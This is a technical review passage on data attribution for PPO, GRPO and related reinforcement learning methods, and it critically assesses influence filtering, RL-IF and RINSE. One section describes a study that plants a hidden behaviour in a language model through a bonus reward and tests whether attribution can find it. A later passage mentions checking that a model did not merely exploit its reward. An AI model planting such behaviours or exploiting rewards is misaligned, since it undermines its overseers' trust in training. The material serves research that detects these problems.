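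This problem doesn't arise if each round has only one update, because the ratios all equal 1 when that update is computed and the data are then discarded. Clipping can matter more as the number of updates per round increases.

**Iterative influence-based filtering.** Hu and colleagues built the first attribution method for PPO. They score each record by the dot product of its PPO gradient with the gradient of a target. For explaining a single decision, the target is the log-probability of that action. For improving the policy, it is

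$$f(\theta)=\text{average of } \hat A\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

over the records of the same round. Using the training records as validation data avoids collecting more, but it also determines what the score measures. At the start of the round, the gradient of *f* is the average policy gradient of all the records. A record therefore gets a negative score if its gradient opposes the average, and the scores add up to a positive number unless the average is zero.

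The general form of the method sums the scores over every update in the round. This would account for a record's own gradient becoming zero, but not for how removing that record changes which others are clipped. To save time, Hu and colleagues' filtering algorithm computes the scores only once, at the starting parameters. In their game and control tasks, each round has 320 updates (2,048 records in batches of 64, over ten epochs). The scores match PPO's calculation exactly for the first update but only approximate the other 319.

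The algorithm drops some or all of the records with negative scores, trains on the rest, collects new data with the resulting policy and repeats. Across six tasks, it needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Random filtering did worse than no filtering, so training on less data doesn't explain the gain. Hu and colleagues tried several values for the share of negative records to drop and reported the best, so a new user would probably see somewhat smaller gains.

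They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. Filtering removed about half of the records in each round. Training with filtering beat standard PPO in fewer than half as many rounds, and total running time fell to about a quarter.

Hu and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring faithfulness. For one round at a time, they removed all the records with negative scores and retrained from the same starting policy. This usually improved the policy's return (its total reward), whereas removing a similar number of random records usually lowered it. The retraining included clipping, so the sign of the scores is evidently useful for a large group of records even though the scores leave out clipping. The test doesn't compare individual scores with individual effects, so a method could pass it while ranking records poorly within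 the removed and kept groups.

Part of the gain from influence filtering may come from finding bad advantage estimates. The records with the lowest influence scores often had advantages with the wrong sign, such as a positive advantage for a step away from the goal. In a small grid game, dropping records whose advantages disagreed with the average observed returns worked about as well as filtering by influence score. In a larger grid world, that rule did worse than standard PPO, while influence filtering still helped.

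Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their score is derived for SGD and is only a proxy for Adam. Five of the six tasks used SGD, so optimizer mismatch affects only the sixth and the language model. They also say the scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning. Training also capped the gradient norm at 0.5, so a score for these runs would have to account for gradient clipping as well as the clipped objective.

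**Influence-Guided PPO.** *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that solve problems step by step. The model writes eight answers to each of 64 questions. Before training on these answers, the method scores each one by the dot product of its PPO gradient with a validation gradient, computed from the ordinary language-modelling loss on human-preferred solutions. It drops answers with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

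The formula for the score includes PPO's clipped loss, but the method evaluates that loss with the same parameters that generated the answers. The ratios are therefore 1, apart from any numerical differences between the generation and training software, so clipping can't affect these scores either. With two epochs and batches of 64, each round has at most 16 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so fewer records may reach the clipping bounds than in the ten-epoch runs of Hu and colleagues.

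Shu and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method significantly beat the baselines (supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and standard PPO) in 36 of 45 comparisons. Llama-3-8B answered 68.3% of grade-school maths problems correctly with their method, compared with 55.7% with PPO. The standard errors come from five runs "of the trained model". If this means that they evaluated one trained model five times, the standard errors leave out the variation between training runs, and the significance tests overstate the evidence for the method.

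The method also has access to human solutions that standard PPO doesn't use during reinforcement learning. Random filtering did worse than influence filtering, so the scores contain useful information, but much of that information could come from the validation data even if the scores aren't faithful. A fairer baseline would give PPO the same solutions as extra training data.

Shu and colleagues also checked the reasoning in correct answers. For the smallest model on maths problems, 30% of the correct answers with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 19% of those with positive scores. The filter therefore seems to favour complete reasoning. However, this comparison doesn't show what would have happened without a given answer, and the plain dot product leaves out the scaling applied by AdamW, the optimizer used in training.

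A single round of PPO is short enough to test directly how much clipping matters. One could keep a buffer fixed and replay its 320 updates 200 times, each time setting a different record's weight to zero throughout. With the small networks that Hu and colleagues used, this takes 64,000 updates of a network with two layers of 64 units. Comparing the measured effects with scores from the start of the round, scores summed over all updates, and exact derivatives would separate the sources of error. Repeating the test with ε so large that nothing is clipped would show how much of the error comes from clipping.

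### Trust regions and KL penalties

PPO's clipping is a simple substitute for a trust region, which directly limits how far the policy may move in a round. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. TRPO, the algorithm that PPO was meant to simplify, maximises the average of $r\hat A$ while keeping the average KL divergence from the old policy below a limit *d*.

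Schulman and colleagues explain that TRPO approximates the objective by a straight line and the KL divergence by a quadratic function. If *g* is the gradient of the objective and *F* the Hessian of the KL divergence at the old policy, the best step under these approximations is

$$\Delta\theta=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g$$

The matrix $F^{-1}$ changes the direction of the step, and the square root rescales the step to reach the limit exactly. Doubling *g* therefore leaves the step unchanged.

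A record can therefore affect the step only by turning it. Holding *F* fixed, removing a small contribution *q* from *g* changes the step by about

$$-\sqrt{\frac{2d}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\left[F^{-1}q-\frac{g^\top F^{-1}q}{g^\top F^{-1}g}\,F^{-1}g\right]$$

The second term in the bracket cancels the part of *q* that lies along *g*. Gradient clipping has a similar effect, but only when the gradient exceeds the clipping threshold, whereas TRPO rescales every step.

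For example, let *F* be diagonal with entries 1 and 4, let *g* be (2, 4) and let *d* be 0.01. The step is then (0.1, 0.05). Removing a record that contributes (0.5, 1), a quarter of the gradient, leaves the step unchanged. Removing a record that contributes (0.5, 0) changes the step to about (0.085, 0.057), so the second parameter moves further even though the record's gradient there is zero. For the second removal, a score that keeps the rescaling factor fixed predicts a step of (0.075, 0.05).

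Real implementations of TRPO make this harder to differentiate because they usually check the new policy and shorten the step if the policy violates the limit or fails to improve the objective. Removing a record can change how many times they shorten the step, which makes the step length jump.

A KL penalty is smoother. In this version of PPO, training maximises the average of

$$r\hat A-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_\theta)$$

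with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows gradually as the policy moves, so no record switches off at a bound. At the old policy, the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. A score from the start of a round therefore can't register the penalty any more than it can register clipping.

Methods that follow the training path can include the penalty, because it adds β*F* to the curvature. The penalty pulls the actual run and the replay towards the old policy they share, so the effect of removing data fades during the round.

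*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang et al., 2026) uses a KL penalty instead of clipping because the kink in the clipped objective fits poorly with a first-order estimate. Its retraining tests therefore don't show how well such an estimate works under clipping.

Changing the objective to make attribution easier may reduce the policy's performance. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best fixed KL penalty 0.72, and the best adaptive penalty 0.74. Using neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. These results come from small networks and may not hold for language models, but someone who switches to a penalty only for attribution would at least need to check the policy's performance.

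Some KL-based rules reintroduce the jumps. The adaptive penalty doubles β for the next round if the KL divergence exceeds 1.5 times its target. With a target of 0.01, removing a record that lowers the divergence from 0.0151 to 0.0149 leaves β unchanged instead of doubling it. Early stopping can also cause jumps within a round. Shu and colleagues stop training on a buffer when the average KL divergence in a batch exceeds 1.5, so if removing a record keeps the average just below that limit, all the remaining updates go ahead.

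### Coupled answers in GRPO

GRPO, an algorithm often used to train language models for reasoning, does without a learned value function. It samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer *i* is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where *R* is the list of rewards in the group. Every answer's advantage now depends on all the other rewards.

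Suppose four answers have rewards (1, 0, 0, 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If we remove the success and recompute, the remaining rewards and advantages are all zero, so the group stops contributing to the policy gradient. A gradient-dot score, however, subtracts only the success's own term and leaves the three failures' terms unchanged.

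Removing a failure also lowers the other advantages, from 1.73 to 1.41 for the success and from −0.58 to −0.71 for each remaining failure.

Differentiating through the normalisation helps only partly. If the successful answer has weight *w* in the group's mean, standard deviation and loss, and the loss is still divided by four, its weighted advantage is $\sqrt{3w}$ and that of each failure is $-\sqrt{w/3}$. Both are $\sqrt w$ times their original values, so the group's whole gradient is scaled by $\sqrt w$. The slope of $\sqrt w$ at *w* = 1 is one half, so extrapolating linearly to *w* = 0 predicts that half of the group's gradient remains, when none does. Without the division by the standard deviation, the same calculation predicts that a quarter remains.

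Which score is right also depends on what "removing an answer" means. If it means deleting the answer's term from the loss but keeping the advantages already computed, the group's contribution is still a sum of separate terms, and the plain score is right for one SGD step. If it means the answer never existed, the advantages must change. It could also mean that the model would have written another answer in its place. Someone auditing a filter that runs after the advantages are computed needs the first meaning, while someone asking why the model learned a behaviour probably needs one of the other two.

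Shu and colleagues chose PPO over GRPO because of this coupling. PPO can have it too, since many implementations rescale the advantages across a batch. Shu and colleagues treat the advantages as fixed, but one answer changes the mean of 64 advantages much less than it changes the mean of four rewards.

Models that score subsets of the data could in principle represent such coupling. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, fit a nonlinear regression that predicts the policy's performance from the set of rollouts used in training. The regression can learn that two rollouts help only together, which a sum of individual scores can't represent. Zhang et al. report a 50% higher rank correlation with leave-one-out effects than earlier methods achieved, but this gain is relative, so the correlation itself may still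 be low.

### Testing attribution on GRPO

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on GRPO using a behaviour whose cause was known. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model first received ten examples linking two made-up words, "frobnitz" and "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, about half of the answers were eligible for a bonus reward of 8, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". The attribution methods then had to find the answers that received the bonus.

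Nautiyal tested the cause by retraining in a closely matched setup where the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the rewarded answers lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while removing the same number of random answers changed nothing. This is good evidence that the rewarded answers as a group strengthened the behaviour. But Nautiyal didn't measure the effect of each answer, so the experiment can't show how well a score predicts the effect of removing a single one.

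When Nautiyal ranked training steps by attribution score, the methods found rewarded answers with a precision of about 0.4, compared with 0.09 by chance. Ranking the steps by gradient length alone, with no reference to the behaviour, gave a precision between 0.39 and 0.42 and matched or beat the best attribution method on two of three seeds.

GRPO's normalisation explains why. A group whose answers all get the same reward has zero advantages and contributes nothing. If one answer gets a bonus and the rewards are otherwise equal, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, as in the example above, whatever the size of the bonus. The planted rewards therefore created long gradients in steps that would otherwise have had short or zero ones, so a step could score high just because its rewards varied.

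Within the early steps that had nonzero gradients, every method was close to chance. This isn't a fair test, because all the answers in a step shared one gradient, and even a perfect ranking of steps could hardly have done better.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer, using new answers from a saved checkpoint because the training logs didn't contain the original text. The test was whether a score ranks an answer with the planted word above one without it from the same group. A result of 0.5 is chance. Answers with the word were also more fluent by this stage of training, so the results below correct for fluency:

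| Seed | Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | Gradient length alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Which measure performs better depends on the seed. Sampling new answers from the same seed-1 checkpoint lowered the similarity result from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer distinguishable from chance, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

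These tests don't isolate the effect of ratio clipping, because the scores for individual answers use the gradient of a log-probability loss on newly sampled text, before any further update could move a ratio away from 1. Nautiyal also compared methods only on how well they found the planted behaviour, so the results are more about localisation than the size of each answer's effect.

Looking at individual tokens gave a more consistent result. The gradient of the planted word had a positive cosine with the gradient of the behaviour on all three seeds, between 0.11 and 0.30. This held only when Nautiyal computed the behaviour's gradient from places where the word occurred in real answers. With the word placed artificially at the start of an answer, the cosine was near zero on two seeds and −0.11 on the third. The gradients of the other tokens in a whole answer may obscure the few that matter.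 But the planted behaviour is a single unusual word, and a behaviour such as flattery has no particular token to look for.

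## Can influence be followed across rounds of reinforcement learning?

In online reinforcement learning, each round's policy collects the data for the next, so removing a record changes both the parameters and the later data. RL-IF, a method by Liu, Tang and colleagues, follows both effects to first order. In retraining tests, its scores did better than gradient-dot scores but correlated with the measured effects at only about 0.2. The tests covered two rounds of training, while a full run can last 500.

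### Replaying old data or collecting new data

Hu and colleagues limited their PPO scores to one round, in which the buffer of records is fixed. They warned that the error from ignoring later data collection might grow exponentially over the rounds.

After removing a record, one can either replay the later rounds on the original run's data or let the changed policy collect new data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that these two methods can give influences of opposite sign. The proof uses a learner that repeatedly chooses between options A and B. When an option yields a reward, the learner raises that option's log-odds by a constant divided by the option's current probability.

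Suppose options A and B both always give a reward, the constant is 1.5, and one early record raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.51. If the next choice is A, the final probability of A is 0.9517 with the record and 0.9526 without it. If the next choice is B, it is 0.0465 with the record and 0.0474 without it. On fixed data, the record lowers the final probability of A by about 0.001 in both cases. With new data, the record also makes A more likely to be the next choice, so the average final probability of A rises from 0.500 to 0.508.

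For this kind of learner, the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as neither option's probability gets close to zero. The paper's bound on the gap also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so it is weak for long runs.

If the learner influences the data it collects only through its own, known action probabilities, we can work out the effect of collecting new data by reweighting each existing record by how much more or less likely the changed policy would be to produce it. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a similar idea to train a starting policy that collects its own data for a later update. Ordinary training of such a policy ignores how its early samples affect later rewards.

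### RL-LOO and the RL-IF recursion

Liu and colleagues call their target RL-LOO. It drops record *z* from one minibatch, then continues training while the changed policy collects new data in every later round. If $\theta'_T$ are the resulting parameters,

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z)=f(\theta'_T)-f(\theta_T)$$

The measurement *f* is the negative of the average $\hat A\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over rollouts from the final policy, so a negative RL-LOO means that removing the record would help. With exact advantages, RL-LOO equals, to first order, the fall in the policy's return when the record is removed. The new rollouts are random, so measuring RL-LOO reliably requires averaging over many retrainings.

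RL-IF starts with the usual push, $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z)$, and follows the SGD recurrence to the end of the record's own round. In update *j* of a later round *t*, the gap becomes

$$\delta_{t,j}=(I-\eta_tH_{t,j})\,\delta_{t,j-1}+B_{t,j}\,\delta_{t,0}$$

$$B_{t,j}=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ell(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a\mid s)^\top$$

where $\delta_{t,0}$ is the gap at the start of the round, when the policy collects its data. The term with the Hessian is the optimization effect, which carries the gap through later updates on unchanged data. The term with *B* is the sampling effect. If the changed policy would take an action more often, that action's gradient gets more weight.

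Suppose a parameter has a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 2 and a gap of 0.05 at the start of a round. The optimization effect shrinks the gap to 0.05 × (1 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.04. The batch holds one record with a gradient of 1, and the log-probability of its action rises by 0.4 per unit of the parameter. The changed policy would therefore take that action about 2% more often (0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02), which changes the gap by −0.1 × 0.02 × 1 = −0.002. The new gap is 0.038.

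One backward pass through training scores every record. The full estimator keeps both terms, and the optimization-only version drops *B*.

*B* is an incomplete estimate of the sampling effect because it includes changes in how often the old policy takes each action but holds PPO's probability ratio fixed. The ratio corrects for those changes. If the old policy's probability of taking an action rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the action appears 10% more often, but the denominator of its ratio also rises by 10%, so the two changes cancel in the expected objective.

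The remaining sampling effect comes from visiting different states and from different advantages. RL-IF largely misses this effect because in practice it uses only the probability of the action given the state, not the probability of reaching that state. A small *B* therefore doesn't show that new data would make little difference.

The KL penalty causes a similar problem. In later rounds, it pulls each run towards its own starting policy, and the two starting policies differ. The recursion treats them as the same, so its estimates of early effects fade too quickly.

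### The bound on the sampling effect

Liu and colleagues also bound the difference between the two estimators. Let $A_t$ be the matrix that carries a gap through round *t* by the optimization effect alone, and $C_t$ the matrix that includes both effects. Over the *h* rounds after the record's own,

$$\Big\|\prod_t C_t-\prod_t A_t\Big\|\le\big(e^{\alpha}h^{\alpha}-1\big)\prod_t\|A_t\|,\qquad \alpha=\frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}$$

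The theorem requires the following:

- The loss is twice differentiable, with gradients no longer than *G* and Hessians no larger than Λ.
- The distribution of rollouts changes smoothly with the policy, and the gradient of its log-probability has an average squared length of at most *L*.
- With *M* updates per round, the learning rate in the *i*th later round is η₀/(*Mi*), and η₀Λ is below 1.

Under this schedule, the learning rate in the tenth later round is a tenth of its value in the first. The paper lists a single learning rate for each task and mentions no decay.

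The bound is useful only if α is small. At α = 0.1, it allows a difference of 18% after two rounds and 106% after 500, relative to the product of the norms of the $A_t$. At α = 1, it allows 444% after two rounds. Liu and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic when η₀Λ is small, but logarithmic growth also requires α(1 + log *h*) to be well below 1.

Their own measurements suggest that the theorem, which requires η₀Λ to be below 1, doesn't cover Ant, a simulated four-legged robot and one of their two main test tasks. The largest curvature there was about 2,400, the learning rate was 0.0001, and each round has at least 20 updates because training makes 20 passes over each buffer. Multiplying these gives an η₀Λ of at least 4.8.

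### Two rounds of retraining

For the LDS test, Liu and colleagues trained with KL-regularised PPO for two consecutive rounds on Ant and on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples each and retrained 32 times without each subset, collecting new rollouts with the changed policy. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors:

| Score | LDS on Ant | LDS on HalfCheetah |
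|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF, optimization only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF, full | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

An LDS of 0.2 is low. If the scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, RL-IF would order two random subsets correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its lead over TracIn is also uncertain, at a little over one standard error on Ant and less than two on HalfCheetah.

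Noise in the retrained models could explain part of the low LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use a classical formula for this effect:

$$\text{observed correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

*R* is the number of retrainings per subset, and λ is the variance of the retraining noise divided by the variance of the true effects. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for LDS. Vary and colleagues estimated a λ of 3.43 for an image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With a λ of 3.43, the noise left after averaging 32 retrainings would lower a correlation by only about 5%. For that many retrainings to leave enough noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.4 to 0.2, λ would have to be 96.

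Such a high value is possible in reinforcement learning, where new rollouts add randomness in every round. In Nautiyal's GRPO experiments, three runs with identical settings ended with the planted behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. Liu and colleagues don't report λ, so the highest LDS a perfect score could reach in their test is unknown. They could estimate it from the retrainings they already have, since Vary and colleagues' correction needs only two retrainings per subset. The correction would raise every method's score by about the same factor, so it wouldn't change their order.

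The full and optimization-only versions did differ on FrozenLake, a small grid game on which Liu and colleagues removed single records over two rounds with new rollouts. The full estimator's correlation with the measured effects was 0.687, compared with 0.461 for the optimization-only version and 0.538 for TracIn. The two lower figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so this is only weak evidence that the sampling term helps.

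**Clipping and Adam.** None of these tests uses PPO's clipped objective. Liu and colleagues derived the method for SGD but trained the Ant and HalfCheetah policies with Adam, and this mismatch may explain some of the error in both LDS tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and cite Deng and colleagues, whose recurrence for AdamW applies to fixed data. A combined method would also need to track how changes in Adam's running averages affect later data collection.

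The LDS test covers only 0.4% of a full Ant run, which has 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues also compared RL-IF's estimates with the effects of removing single records over one to five rounds, but they held the later rollouts fixed, so this comparison tests only the optimization effect. RL-IF's correlation with the measured effects was high and fell slowly as they added rounds, while TracIn did well only over one round.

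*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* describes a way to extend the test gradually. The later data can change in response to the removal for *L* rounds, after which training continues but the learner's way of collecting data is held at its original form. If the measured effect stops changing as *L* grows, a short horizon for data collection is enough.

### Records that look harmful at first

A record can make the policy worse at the next update and still help it later. Suppose a record's contribution to the update has a harmful part of 0.10 in a direction of curvature 2 and a helpful part of 0.05 in a flat direction. The net harm right after the update is 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, five more updates shrink the harmful part to 0.033 and leave the helpful part at 0.05, for a net benefit of 0.017. New data can also reverse the sign of a record's influence, for example if a manoeuvre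 that loses reward lets the next policy reach states where it can learn to land.

Liu and colleagues give two examples from LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Records of actions that steadied the craft looked harmful over a short horizon but improved the policy over a longer one. More generally, scores over a short horizon overestimated the long-term value of records from late in an episode. Liu and colleagues measured these effects by removing single records, a method they describe elsewhere as very noisy. The general pattern is therefore stronger evidence than the two examples.

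Driving experiments provide a clearer case. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car whose policy is a table with a value for each action in each situation. They then replayed the training log without the "bad experiences", such as collisions, leaving the road or driving too close to an obstacle. On the full driving task, the original policy reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while the replayed policy reached it from none. Keeping the bad experiences but deleting their penalties also reduced the number to zero. The car evidently needed these records to learn what to avoid.

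The replay is exact for this log, but Irfan and colleagues note that it doesn't model how retraining would change exploration. A car that had never learned to avoid the edge of the road would probably drive off it again and collect new examples of the same mistake.

Many other reinforcement learning agents keep old records in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. For these agents, *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) defines a record's influence by repeating all the policy updates without it. Doing this for each record takes too much computation, so the paper proposes an estimate that avoids retraining.

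### Filtering with RINSE

Liu and colleagues use the optimization-only scores in a data filter called RINSE:

1. Train normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the return falls.
2. Score all the records from these rounds by their effect on the last policy.
3. Drop some of the records with the most negative scores.
4. Go back to the policy from before step 1 and retrain on the remaining records.

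Step 4 reuses the stored rollouts, so the removals don't change the later data in each window. The optimization effect is therefore the right one to estimate here, and RINSE's success is not evidence about the sampling effect.

Across six control and navigation tasks, Liu and colleagues report that RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than standard PPO to reach the same performance, though the figures for the separate tasks average to about 44%. Iterative influence-based filtering, which looks at only one round, needed about 32% fewer. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on following influence across rounds. RINSE trains twice on each window, and its total running time was lower than standard PPO's on four tasks but higher on Ant and FrozenLake.

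Besides the scores, the early-stopping rule contributes a lot to RINSE's gain on Ant and BipedalWalker, two of the tasks where the method looked best. When Liu and colleagues replaced the rule with a fixed number of rounds, training on both tasks became slow and erratic. Lengthening the window stopped helping at about five rounds, and the longest windows sometimes made the selection slightly worse.

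The toxicity experiment used GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, trained with Adam, LoRA and a KL penalty. In each of 300 rounds, the model completed 64 prompts and received a higher reward for less toxic text. RINSE scored records over two rounds. It reached standard PPO's best test toxicity more than three times as fast as PPO did and more than twice as fast as one-round filtering, even though each of its training steps took about 1.5 times as long as PPO's.

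The experiment measured test toxicity with a different classifier from the one used for the reward, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned to exploit the reward. At the same toxicity level, the RINSE model's text was also at least as fluent and varied as the baseline's. These results are good evidence that the filter is useful for training. The experiment didn't measure the effects of removing particular responses, so it can't show whether the scores were faithful.
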